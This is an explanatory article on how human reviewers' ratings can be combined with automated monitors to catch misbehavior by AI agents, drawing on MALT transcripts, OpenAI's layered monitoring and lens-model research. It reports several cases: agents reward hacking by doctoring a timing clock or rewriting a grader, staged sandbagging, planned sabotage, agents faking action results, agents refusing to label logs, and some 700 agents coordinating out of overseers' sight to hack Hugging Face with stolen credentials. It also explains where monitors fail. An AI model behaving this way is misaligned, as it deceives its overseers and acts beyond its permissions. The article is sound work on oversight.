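# Combining human reviewers' ratings with automated monitors to detect AI misbehavior

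## How monitors and human reviewers watch AI systems

Companies that build AI systems monitor them in testing and in everyday use. Much of this monitoring now focuses on agents, which are AI models that work through long tasks by themselves, writing and running code, searching the web and sending requests to other machines. Each run leaves a transcript containing the instructions, the agent's actions, their results and often the agent's written reasoning (its chain of thought). People can't read so many transcripts, so companies use software to check most of them.

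A monitor is software that scores a case for suspected misbehavior. A case can be a single output, a single action or a whole transcript. A reviewer is a person who judges the same kinds of cases, and a rating is the judgment the reviewer records, which can be a label, a score out of ten or a probability. A developer with both monitors and reviewers has to decide how to combine the monitors' scores with the reviewers' ratings.

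Monitoring is one of several ways to look for problems in AI systems, and it covers what they do during training and use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it alongside fixed tests for known risks and adversarial audits, which deliberately stress-test a model. OpenAI also discusses a weakness of fixed tests, which a model may recognize as tests.

### What counts as misbehavior

Most of the misbehavior discussed here appears in MALT, a set of agent transcripts that METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published with labels from human reviewers. Cheating on a test is usually called reward hacking. One MALT agent, asked to speed up a training script, skipped the training and passed off a link to the original model's file as the trained model. Sandbagging, or hiding abilities, means doing worse than one could, perhaps so that an evaluator will not rate the model as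 dangerous. Sabotage is deliberate damage to the work. Another MALT agent, acting on METR's instructions, planned a subtle error in a decryption routine so that the answer would come out wrong. Models can also deceive users. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test set for monitors, includes answers with fabricated citations.

It can be hard to tell what counts as misbehavior. An agent that gives up with half its budget left may be sandbagging, or it may just be stuck. METR counts an attempt as misbehavior even when it fails, partly because it is unclear what success would be for many of these behaviors. Yang and colleagues had two domain experts read each candidate case of what they call specification gaming (exploiting loopholes in the task or the scoring) and kept only the cases on which both agreed, since gaming and incompetence can look alike. So people make judgments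 before any monitor runs, when they decide what it should look for.

Monitors differ in their input. A probe is a small statistical model that takes in activations, the internal numbers that the watched model computes as it works. The watched model computes these anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. A language model used as a monitor reads the transcript. METR split each transcript into chunks, began every chunk with the transcript's first five messages to include the task description, and asked the model for a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. Human reviewers also read the transcript, or as much of it as they have time for, and can investigate a suspicion further by checking the test scores or the agent's other runs.

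Some kinds of misbehavior are harder to detect from a transcript than others. When METR hid the agent's reasoning from its monitors, detection of reward hacking hardly changed, probably because the cheating is visible in the code (METR had only a few runs for this comparison). Detection of sandbagging got clearly worse. METR also expects skilled sandbagging to look like the honest work of a weaker model. If so, neither a monitor nor a person could detect it from one transcript, and someone would have to compare results across many tasks.

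### Three roles for a rating

In another MALT transcript, an agent had to speed up code for graphics chips. It tampered with the clock that the scorer relied on, so that a second of real time would count as a thousandth of a second. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini model, gave the run a 0 and wrote that the agent had made only valid improvements. A reviewer who read the transcript and noticed the change to the clock might rate the same run 9 out of 10 for cheating.

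When the reviewer's 9 is used as an input, a fixed rule combines it with the monitor's output and any other ratings into a single score. Whether the 9 triggers the alarm depends on the weights chosen beforehand. Suppose the monitor scored the run 0 and the alarm sounds at 5. A plain average gives 4.5, so the run passes. A rule that gives the reviewer two thirds of the weight produces a 6, and the alarm sounds.

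If the human reviewer's rating is treated as a rival to the monitor's score, the developer compares the two instead of combining them in a formula. Here the reviewer's rating is 9 and the monitor's is 0. A gap that wide is useful to know about because a monitor that misses one doctored clock will probably miss the next.

If the reviewer's rating is final, it overrides the monitor's score of 0 and the run counts as cheating. This arrangement is less safe than it looks because it works only if the reviewer sees the run. A developer who sends reviewers only the runs that the monitor has flagged would never have sent this one.

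### A pipeline from October 2026

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own models internally. The system has four layers of software, backed by human reviewers.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which take so little compute to run that they work well as a first filter. Layer 1 is a language model that judges cases. OpenAI calls it a "model-based reviewer", but it is software and therefore a monitor. In layers 2 and 3, agents investigate the suspicious cases. Finally, the system alerts people to urgent cases so that they can step in before an incident grows.

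Human reviewers in this system judge a small number of cases, late in the process. They can decide what to do about an alert, but a reviewer who sees the software's verdict first may follow it even when it is wrong. Because they see only alerts, reviewers cannot catch cases that an earlier layer dropped. To find those, OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and red-teams the monitors (deliberately attacks them to find gaps).

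OpenAI's coding product also now involves people only at the last stage of review. Codex, an agent that writes software, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little harm. Until April 2026, a cautious user had to approve actions that crossed the sandbox's boundary. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a second agent that approves or denies these actions instead. In their illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. The second agent reviews the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex finds a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials, so the user is interrupted 3 times instead of 720. They report that interruptions fell roughly 200-fold across real sessions.

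The case for the change is good. Most of the 720 requests are mundane, and users who tire of them switch to a mode with no checks, which is worse than an imperfect monitor. Still, nobody reviews the 713 approvals. Trębacz and colleagues write that the monitor catches "many of the actions humans would want stopped", so it may let others through.

### How monitors score against human labels

Two rates describe how well a monitor works. The true positive rate is the share of real misbehavior that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Yang and colleagues instead report the miss rate, which is the share of misbehavior the monitor fails to flag, and call the false positive rate the false alarm rate. A monitor that gives scores can have many pairs of rates, because the developer chooses the score at which it flags a case. Lowering this threshold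 catches more misbehavior but also flags more harmless cases. Yang and colleagues found a similar tradeoff between monitors. Among the 22 language models they tested, those with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms.

Measuring either rate requires a set of cases whose correct labels are known. One such set is MALT, which contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 tasks in software and research. Contractors and METR employees reviewed 2,690 of them by hand and found 1,014 harmless runs and 1,676 with at least one of the listed behaviors. METR tested its monitors only on these reviewed runs. It presumes the other 8,229 are harmless but estimates that about 6% of them are not. A perfect monitor tested on the unreviewed runs would therefore appear to have a false positive rate of about 6%, solely because of wrong labels.

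METR reported its results at a false positive rate of 5% because that produced about as many false alarms as its researchers had time to check during an evaluation. At that rate, METR's best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran the tests for *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, an article in their newsletter Free Systems. They used two of METR's original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs, and Hall and Thompson didn't try a new prompt because they wanted a clean comparison with METR. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False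 Alarms*, OpenTools' news summary of the retest, gives 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and a range of 71% to 81% on sandbagging.

Some misbehavior is easy to detect. While building a system to solve a programming contest problem, OpenAI's o3 model found that it shared a code library with the grader and rewrote the scoring function so that every submission would pass. Its reasoning described what it was doing. All the monitors agreed with the human reviewers that this was reward hacking, as they should in a case this clear.

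METR's best monitor was also GPT-5, so a newer model does not explain the rise from 87% to 98%. MALT contains only 103 unprompted runs labeled as reward hacking, and with so few, chance alone could shift a rate of 87% by six or seven points in either direction. The 98% figure is fine for calculations, but a developer should not count on achieving it.

The 80% detection rate for sandbagging on MALT needs more caution, because nearly all of that sandbagging is staged. METR looked for natural examples of the serious kinds and found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and had another model remove mentions of those instructions from the reasoning. METR says the results are often obvious, so the 80% rate applies to clumsy sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test. One team trained five models, some of which hid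 their abilities under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Methods that looked only at a model's outward behavior failed when the model imitated a weaker one well.

All these figures measure how often monitors agreed with human reviewers, because human labels served as the standard of truth. Wherever the two disagreed, the monitor was counted as wrong. The figures also leave out any misbehavior that nobody found. METR found its reward-hacking runs through odd scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, and then had people confirm them. A run that cheated but had an ordinary score and contained none of the keywords could easily have stayed out of the data, and missing it would not have counted against any monitor.

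### Base rates and false alarms

Whether a false positive rate of 5% is low depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that contain misbehavior.

Suppose an AI company uses a monitor to check 100,000 cases in a week, and 100 of them contain misbehavior, a base rate of 0.1%. A monitor with a true positive rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 5% would catch 98 of the 100 bad cases and wrongly flag 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Of the 5,093 flagged cases, only 98, or 1.9%, would contain misbehavior.

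The general rule, with b for the base rate, is:

share of flags that are real = (true positive rate × b) ÷ (true positive rate × b + false positive rate × (1 − b))

Nothing about the monitor changes in the following table except the stream of cases that it watches.

| Base rate | Real cases in 100,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,800 | 4,500 | 69% |
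| 1% | 1,000 | 980 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 98 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | about 10 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |

Test results can mislead for the same reason. Yang and colleagues paired every bad case in their test set with a harmless one, which is a sensible way to measure both rates but sets the base rate at 50%. If the same monitor were run on their 3,010 cases, about 95% of its flags would be real. METR warns readers not to treat the share of bad runs in MALT as an estimate of how often models misbehave.

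A better true positive rate would barely help the company with 100,000 cases, since even perfect detection would catch only two more instances of misbehavior. The larger problem is the false positive rate, which would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the flags to be real. METR concedes that its monitors still have a lot of room to improve for users who can accept very few false positives.

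OpenTools reports a lower ratio of false alarms to real catches from the retest, 3,000 to 2,000. With a 98% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, that ratio implies a base rate of roughly 3%, which would mean a great deal of misbehavior. Hall and Thompson find the monitors extremely useful for estimating how common bad behavior is on average, but they do not think the models they tested are a feasible way to catch nearly every instance.

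The same arithmetic explains why OpenAI's pipeline has layers. The first monitor raises the base rate from 0.1% in the full stream to 1.9% among the cases it flags. If a second monitor with the same two rates reads those flagged cases and makes its mistakes independently of the first, it keeps 96 of the real cases and only about 250 of the false alarms, so 28% of the remaining flags are real. Independence is a strong assumption, since a case that looks suspicious to one piece of software may well look suspicious to another.

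### When software reads the flags too

Reading 5,093 flagged cases at ten minutes each would take about 850 hours. An obvious remedy is to have AI do the follow-up as well, which METR has had to try under pressure. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to talk to one another on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. The news outlet Semafor likened the volume of text to about 10,000 novels. The team had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied.

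METR says that using analysis agents lowered its confidence. The agents made errors that the team did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's account never clearly identified this as malicious, and a second analysis agent, which METR brought in to review the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

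Deception was also a worry because GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. METR saw no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

Spot checks, the usual solution, were difficult here because the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages of reports, often hard to follow, about transcripts that were also hard to follow. The team deferred to the agents to a substantial extent. About 7% of the transcripts were also partly false because the agents being analyzed had faked the results of some of their own actions in small trials of a method for fooling the scorer. An automated search for this tampering missed several instances that the team knew about.

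METR judged that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. But it also believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would not have made most of the errors that its analysis agents made.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tested whether an audit before release would expose three saboteur models. The automated auditing agent found one on its own. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the software had ranked highest for concerning behavior. Three models is a tiny sample, but in this case a human reader noticed evidence that the ranking and the automated report had failed to bring out.

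Such reading is expensive. Suppose the company with 100,000 cases can pay for 500 careful ratings a week. If reviewers rated a random tenth of the flagged cases, they would find nine or ten real ones. If they rated random cases from the whole stream, they would more likely than not find none, but only checks of unflagged cases can show what the monitor misses. The company could also feed the ratings into a combined score, which might improve the verdicts on cases that no person will read. With so few ratings, the company has to choose which of these uses to prioritize.

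## What makes a reviewer's ratings accurate: the lens model

However the company allocates its 500 ratings a week, they are useful only if the reviewers are usually right. Reviewers cannot observe a hidden ability or an intention to cheat, so they have to infer from a transcript whether the agent misbehaved. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who began studying perception in the 1930s, thought that all judgment works this way. People cannot directly observe what they are judging, so they rely on cues, which are observable signs that go along with it more or less reliably. A doctor judging how severe a cancer is, for example, relies on symptoms and biopsy slides. In Brunswik's lens model, the cues stand between the truth and the judge, as a lens stands between an object and the eye.

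For a reviewer of transcripts, the cues might include edits to test files, network calls that the task does not explain, and a final report that does not match what the agent did. Each can be innocent. An agent may edit a test because the test was broken, or make a network call to download a code library.

Every cue has one relationship with whether the AI misbehaved and another with the reviewer's ratings, and the two can differ. For example, unexplained network calls might be almost as common in harmless runs as in bad ones. A reviewer who gives a high suspicion rating whenever one appears would then be relying heavily on a weak cue.

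### The lens model equation

In 1964 a group of psychologists turned Brunswik's picture into statistics, and the version by one of them, Tucker, became standard. It requires a set of cases for which the truth is known, a number for each cue in each case, and one person's ratings of all the cases. Researchers then fit two linear regressions to the same cues. A linear regression predicts one quantity as a weighted sum of others, with the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. With X₁ to Xₖ for the cues, the two are:

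truth = βₑ₁X₁ + … + βₑₖXₖ + εₑ

rating = βₛ₁X₁ + … + βₛₖXₖ + εₛ

The β's are the weights and the ε's are the errors, with e for the environment and s for the subject, meaning the person who judges. The correlation between the ratings and the truth, r, is the person's achievement. It is 1 if the ratings follow the truth perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relation to it. The lens model equation breaks r into four parts:

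r = G·Re·Rs + C·√((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

Re is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the truth and the best weighted sum of the cues. It is low when bad runs and harmless runs look alike. Rs is the consistency of the judge, the correlation between the ratings and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. It falls when a reviewer rates similar runs differently, perhaps from tiredness. G, or matching, is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and it is highest when the reviewer weights the cues in proportion to their real importance. C is the correlation between the errors of the two weighted sums, so it covers what both leave out. A reviewer who notices something real that is missing from the list of cues will have a positive C.

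The equation follows from algebra and doesn't depend on how people think. Each regression splits its target into a predicted part and an error, and the errors are uncorrelated with the cues. Ratings can therefore correlate with the truth only through the predicted parts or through the errors. The standard deviations of the predicted parts are Re times that of the truth and Rs times that of the ratings. Multiplying these two fractions by G, the correlation between the predicted parts, gives the first term, G·Re·Rs. For the errors, the fractions are √(1 − Re²) and √(1 − Rs²), and multiplying them by the correlation between the errors gives the second term.

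Suppose that the three transcript cues are uncorrelated and all variables are standardized. The true weights are 0.5 for test edits, 0.2 for network calls and 0.5 for a mismatched report. A reviewer who worries about data theft uses 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. Then Re and Rs are both 0.73, G is 0.83 and, if C is zero, r is 0.45. Learning the right proportions would raise G to 1 and r to 0.54. Raising consistency (Rs) to 0.9 with the original proportions would raise r about as much, to 0.55. If the reviewer instead picked up evasive wording that nobody had listed as a cue, so that C was 0.3, r would rise from 0.45 to 0.59. C also shows whether a rating can add anything to a score that already contains the cues.

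### How accurate people are on average

*Determinants of linear judgment*, a working paper by Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), pooled lens-model results from 78 papers written between 1954 and 2006. These covered 259 judgment tasks, such as diagnosing pneumonia, forecasting hail and predicting violence among prison inmates. In the average task, 19 people judged 88 cases each, and all the tasks together included almost 320,000 judgments.

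Mean achievement was 0.55, and the component means were 0.81 for G, 0.79 for Re, 0.80 for Rs and 0.05 for C. With these means, the equation gives 0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80 = 0.512 for the part that runs through the cues and 0.05 × 0.368 = 0.018 for the rest, or 0.53 in total. This is slightly below 0.55 partly because multiplying the means ignores correlations between the components. People tended to be more consistent on tasks where they matched the environment well, and this correlation of 0.42 alone adds about 0.01 to mean achievement. Some tasks also lacked figures for one or more components, so the means do not all cover the same tasks.

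The journal version of *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, give its means as 0.56 for achievement, 0.80 for G, 0.80 for Re and 0.81 for Rs. Each is within 0.01 of the working paper's mean.

A correlation of 0.55 is probably too high an estimate for people who review transcripts. In 186 of the 259 tasks, people could practice over several rounds of cases, and their mean achievement was 0.60. In the 67 tasks without practice, it was 0.44. Transcript reviewers may never find out which of their ratings were wrong, so 0.44 seems the better guide.

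Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, included only studies without feedback or a chance to learn, reasoning that managers and doctors rarely get reliable feedback in daily life. Across 31 studies covering 49 tasks, they found a mean achievement of 0.39. They then corrected for measurement error, which pulls correlations toward zero. Such error arises because a test score used as the truth is slightly inaccurate, and because a person may judge the same case differently the second time. The correction raised achievement to 0.45 and also raised G, Re and Rs.

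The corrected figure is partly an assumption, because many studies did not report how reliable their measurements were. For judges in education and psychology, for example, Kaufmann and colleagues assumed a reliability of 0.90. The figure also doesn't measure what a developer needs to know, because the correction removes noise from the judge's own inconsistency, which is still present in the ratings a company pays for. But errors in the truth labels make good reviewers look worse than they are, so a developer should correct for those errors if it can.

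Averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the studies that Kaufmann and colleagues collected, the correlation between judgments and outcomes was 0.96 for four weather forecasters predicting the next day's highest temperature, and −0.01 for eighteen psychologists and case managers predicting which inmates would become violent. It was 0.23 for six experienced polygraph interpreters judging who had committed a theft, a task closer to transcript review.

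### What makes a case hard to judge

People judge less accurately when there are more cues. Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean achievement of 0.63 with two cues and 0.51 with more than three. Consistency hardly changed, but matching fell from 0.88 to 0.71, so people had trouble giving many cues the right weights. Reviewers may have the same trouble with a long transcript, which contains far more than three cues.

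Having reviewers fill in a checklist of cues as they read the transcript seems safer than giving them a short list of pre-scored cues in its place. Among the tasks with more than three cues, people did better when they found and assessed the cues themselves (0.62) than when researchers supplied the values (0.46). They were less consistent but matched the environment better. Across all tasks, C was also higher when people found their own cues (0.13 against 0.03), which suggests that they were using information the researchers had not listed. The comparison is rough, because it is between 27 tasks and 67 others that differed in many ways.

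Achievement also depends on the pattern of the true weights. It averaged 0.66 when all cues were equally important and 0.51 when each cue outweighed all the lesser ones combined. Some misbehavior has the second pattern. In the MALT run with the doctored clock, the change to the clock is enough to establish misbehavior, however good the rest of the agent's work is. A reviewer who forms a general impression from many signs will tend to underrate the misbehavior in a run like that.

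Hiring experts may not make ratings much more accurate. After adjusting for how predictable the tasks were, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their own rules more consistently than novices but did not weight the cues any better, and their achievement was no higher. Kaufmann and colleagues' corrected achievement figures are 0.47 for experts and 0.46 for students. However, few of these studies gave experts and students the same task, so the comparison may partly reflect harder tasks for the experts.

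### What feedback teaches a reviewer

Researchers distinguish three main kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback gives the judge the right answer for each case. Cognitive feedback describes the judge's habits, such as how much weight they have given each cue in past ratings. Task information describes how strongly each cue correlates with the truth.

In the tasks with practice, achievement rose by an average of 0.18 from a starting level of 0.41, over about 100 cases. Karelaia and Hogarth then examined what explained the size of the gains, adjusting for people's starting levels. Outcome feedback and cognitive feedback made no detectable difference, but task information increased the product of matching and consistency, which is the part of achievement that depends on the person. The evidence for task information is limited, because the same analysis found no significant effect on achievement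 itself.

The result still makes sense, because even a good rule gives some wrong answers when cues are unreliable. A reviewer who flags a run and learns only that it was harmless cannot tell whether the rule was bad or the case was unusual. It would be more useful to learn that, say, 70% of past runs with edited scoring code turned out to be cheating, compared with 4% of those with unexplained network calls. Only a developer with well-checked past cases can supply such figures.

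Cognitive feedback may still be useful for another purpose. Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce (1990), in *Clinical Judgment Analysis*, reviewed studies in which doctors judged "paper patients", written cases that list symptoms and test results. Paper patients let researchers give every doctor the same evidence, and they were a reasonably good substitute for real ones. In one study of rheumatologists, judgments of real patients correlated at 0.9 with judgments of the same patients on paper.

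The doctors knew little about their own rules. Regression models fitted to rheumatologists' judgments explained 88% of the variation in their judgments of new cases, while the rheumatologists' own descriptions of how they weighed the evidence explained only 34%. In a study of ear infections, two doctors described rules that would have led them to the same diagnosis in 80% of cases, but models of their actual judgments predicted agreement in 58%. Reviewers who accept the same written definition of reward hacking may likewise apply different definitions when they rate.

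Discussion did little to improve agreement between two clinicians who wanted to admit the same kinds of patients to a trial. Their ratings of 90 paper patients correlated at 0.63. After discussing their decisions for an hour, they judged 30 more, and the correlation was 0.64. They then spent another hour looking at graphs of the weights each had actually been using, and the correlation rose to 0.76. In a clinic where three doctors could see one another's models and the rating each model predicted for every incoming patient, the correlation between two of the doctors' models rose from 0.54 to 0.99 in three months.

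These gains are in agreement, which can rise without any improvement in accuracy. Two reviewers may converge on the same mistaken weights. A second opinion is then less useful, because both reviewers will miss the same cases.

### Judging someone who has something to hide

An agent that is sandbagging or sabotaging its work may try to look normal, whereas most lens-model tasks, such as diagnosing pneumonia or forecasting hail, involve no deception. Human lie detection is a closer comparison. People who watch or read statements and guess which are lies are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

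People are poor at detecting lies mainly because liars and honest people behave so much alike. Hartwig and Bond combined several sets of studies in a lens model to test another popular explanation, that people look for the wrong signs, such as averted eyes. They estimated achievement at 0.21, the product of Re (0.36), Rs (0.63) and G (0.93). The high G means that the matching is excellent, and the low Re is what limits accuracy. The table compares these figures with the averages for other tasks.

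| Source | Achievement | G | Re | Rs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karelaia and Hogarth, working paper | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, before correction | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, after correction | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Hartwig and Bond, lies | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.63 |

With numbers like these, training people to weight the cues perfectly would raise achievement only from 0.21 to 0.23. If lies were as easy to predict from cues as the average criterion in the working paper, the same judges would reach 0.46.

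The value of 0.93 for G is less certain than the other figures because no study had measured G directly. Hartwig and Bond calculated it from the lens model equation by assuming that C was zero. If C is instead between 0.02 and 0.06, as in other lens-model research, G would be between 0.73 and 0.86. That is still about as high as on ordinary tasks, so the main conclusion holds.

The judges look slightly worse when the cues are examined individually. Across 57 cues, those associated with being judged a liar were mostly those associated with lying (the correlation was 0.59). But the average strength of a cue's correlation was 0.25 with judgments and only 0.09 with actual lying, so people read far too much into the cues. They were especially suspicious of speakers who seemed incompetent, although incompetence was almost unrelated to lying in the few studies that measured both. A transcript reviewer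 could similarly mistake an agent's poor performance for a sign of misbehavior when the agent is just stuck.

Judging these lies is only partly comparable to reviewing agents. Most of the lies came from experiments in which participants, typically students, made statements on an assigned topic, and the judges had little evidence beyond how the speakers talked and behaved. A transcript also records what the agent did, which a reviewer can check against the agent's report. Re should therefore be high for tampering with a scorer, though probably not for skilled sandbagging. For detecting sandbagging, an extra source of evidence, such as the agent's scores on related tasks, would probably help more than another hour of reviewer training.

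### Applying the equation to transcripts

A developer who wants to measure these quantities for its own reviewers needs cases where the truth is known. If it treated MALT's human labels as the truth, r would only measure agreement with MALT's reviewers. Planted cases avoid this problem because whoever planted the misbehavior knows it is there, but they may be easier to spot than real misbehavior.

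The base rate also affects r, the correlation between a reviewer's verdicts and the truth. Suppose a reviewer flags 98% of bad cases and 5% of harmless ones, the same rates as the monitor in the earlier example. On a test set that is half misbehavior, r is 0.93. In a stream where 0.1% of cases are bad, r is 0.13, although the reviewer is just as good at telling bad cases from harmless ones. Developers should therefore not compare r across sets with different base rates, or conclude from an r of 0.13 that a reviewer is incompetent. Karelaia and Hogarth add that correlations implicitly treat errors in either direction as equally serious, but a missed act of sabotage can do far more harm than spending ten minutes on a false alarm.

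A linear model gives each cue one fixed weight, which causes a further difficulty with long texts. Editing a test file is much stronger evidence of misbehavior if the task was to pass the tests than if it was to repair them. A reviewer who takes this into account is reasoning well, but if the regression's only cue is "edited a test file", the resulting differences in ratings will count as noise and lower Rs. Brunswik expected people to switch between cues as circumstances required, and Karelaia and Hogarth concede that one set of weights per person cannot represent this.

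Repeated cases can help separate good judgment from noise. Several of the studies that Kirwan and colleagues reviewed included duplicate patients. Most doctors' two ratings of the same patient correlated at 0.7 or higher, though for a few doctors on some tasks the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. A developer could put duplicate transcripts into the queue, far enough apart that reviewers don't remember them. If a reviewer with a low Rs rates the duplicates alike, the list of cues is probably missing something the reviewer uses, whereas different ratings show that the reviewer is inconsistent.

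## Replacing the reviewer with a model of the reviewer

A reviewer who gives the same transcript a 3 on Monday and a 7 on Friday is wrong at least once. A formula avoids this kind of error because it always gives the same cues the same score. Judgmental bootstrapping takes advantage of that by replacing a judge with a statistical model of the judge's own past ratings. (Statisticians also use "bootstrapping" for a method of resampling data, which is unrelated.)

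To model a transcript reviewer, a developer would list the cues, such as edits to test files and unexplained network calls, and record a number for each cue in a few hundred runs. The reviewer would rate the same runs. The developer would then fit the second regression of the lens model, which predicts the ratings from the cues. For each new run, software would use the regression's weights to compute a weighted sum of the cues, which would replace the reviewer's rating.

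None of these steps requires knowing which runs contained misbehavior, which makes the method attractive for overseeing AI, where this is often unknown. The main finding is that a model built only from a person's ratings is often more accurate than the person, which is surprising because the model is built without the correct answers.

### Psychologists against their own models

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, compared 29 clinical psychologists with models of themselves. The psychologists had to distinguish psychotic patients, who have lost contact with reality, from neurotic patients, who have not. They rated 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all with a clear diagnosis on record, using each patient's 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Goldberg then modeled each psychologist by fitting a regression to their ratings.

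The psychologists' ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28 on average, and the models' at 0.31. The gain was small but consistent, with 86% of the models beating the psychologist they were based on. Many clinicians believed that this diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the scores. The models were weighted sums, which cannot represent such patterns, so the task should have favored the psychologists.

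Testing a model on the same cases used to fit its weights gives it an unfair advantage. Goldberg therefore also built models from a tenth of the profiles and compared them with the psychologists on the other nine tenths. The models still did better 72% of the time.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than modeling one of them. The average correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, and a model of the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Goldberg suggested that pooling judges may generally improve accuracy more than modeling them, but pooling requires every judge to rate every case. A developer who can't have a whole panel rate every case could have it rate a sample and use a model of the panel for the rest.

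Modeling only the best reviewer would be better still. Goldberg's most accurate model reached 0.43, well above the panel. But he found no dependable way to identify the best judge without knowing the diagnoses. Consistency was unrelated to accuracy, and models of the psychologists who differed most from the panel were either very good or very bad.

### When the model beats the judge

The lens model equation shows when to expect a model to win. The judge's correlation with the truth is

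r = G·Re·Rs + C·√((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

The model is a weighted sum of the cues, so it is perfectly consistent and has no error term. Setting Rs to 1 removes the second part of the equation and leaves the model's correlation with the truth, G·Re. The difference between the two is

G·Re − r = G·Re·(1 − Rs) − C·√((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

The model is therefore more accurate whenever

G·Re·(1 − Rs) > C·√((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

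The left side is how much the judge loses through inconsistency, and the right side is how much the judge gains from knowledge that the weighted sum leaves out, such as an unlisted cue or an informative combination of listed ones.

With the averages from Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper, the left side is 0.81 × 0.79 × 0.20 = 0.128 and the right side is 0.05 × 0.368 = 0.018. For the judge to match the model, C would have to rise from 0.05 to about 0.35. The table gives the same calculation for Goldberg's psychologists and for the lie-detection studies that Hartwig and Bond combined.

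| Judges | G | Re | Rs | Actual C | C needed to match the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 259 tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Goldberg's psychologists, individually | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Goldberg's psychologists, as a panel | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Lie-catchers | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0 (assumed) | 0.17 |

The panel beat its model because averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency from its ratings, and modeling them discarded some valid knowledge that a weighted sum could not capture. The same could happen with one very consistent reviewer. At a consistency of 0.95, with G and Re at their averages, a C of 0.17 would be enough for the reviewer to match the model.

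Judges also need less extra knowledge to beat their models when the cues predict the truth poorly. This may be true of skilled sandbagging, so a reviewer who notices something the cues leave out could be worth keeping.

Across their 259 tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean accuracy of 0.64 for the models and 0.55 for the judges. They calculated the models' accuracy as G·Re instead of testing the models on new cases, which they consider the only real test, so the gap of 0.09 may be somewhat too large. The models' advantage was larger when judges had little expertise and no chance to learn, and smaller when judges had to find the cues themselves. Transcript reviewers often get little feedback, which suggests a larger advantage for the models, but they also find their own cues, which suggests a smaller one.

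### Why even random weights can work

Goldberg thought that a model of a judge predicts better than the judge because it keeps the judge's policy and discards the noise. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the same Oregon institute, also gave this explanation in a 1971 study of admissions to the University of Oregon's graduate program in psychology. An admissions committee had rated applicants, and faculty members later rated the students who enrolled. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reports that the correlation with the faculty's ratings was 0.19 for the committee and 0.25 for a model of the committee. The model used test scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of the applicant's college.

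That comparison is weak evidence by itself. Dawes acknowledges in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the committee had changed its rating scale over the years, so its correlation is based on only 23 of the 111 students. With 23 students, a measured correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6.

By 1972 Dawes had also decided that his explanation was wrong. He had wondered whether the judge's weights mattered at all, and asked an assistant to replace them with random ones. The assistant scaled every cue so that higher values went with higher outcomes, then drew 10,000 sets of random positive weights for each task. The table shows the average correlations with the truth.

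| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
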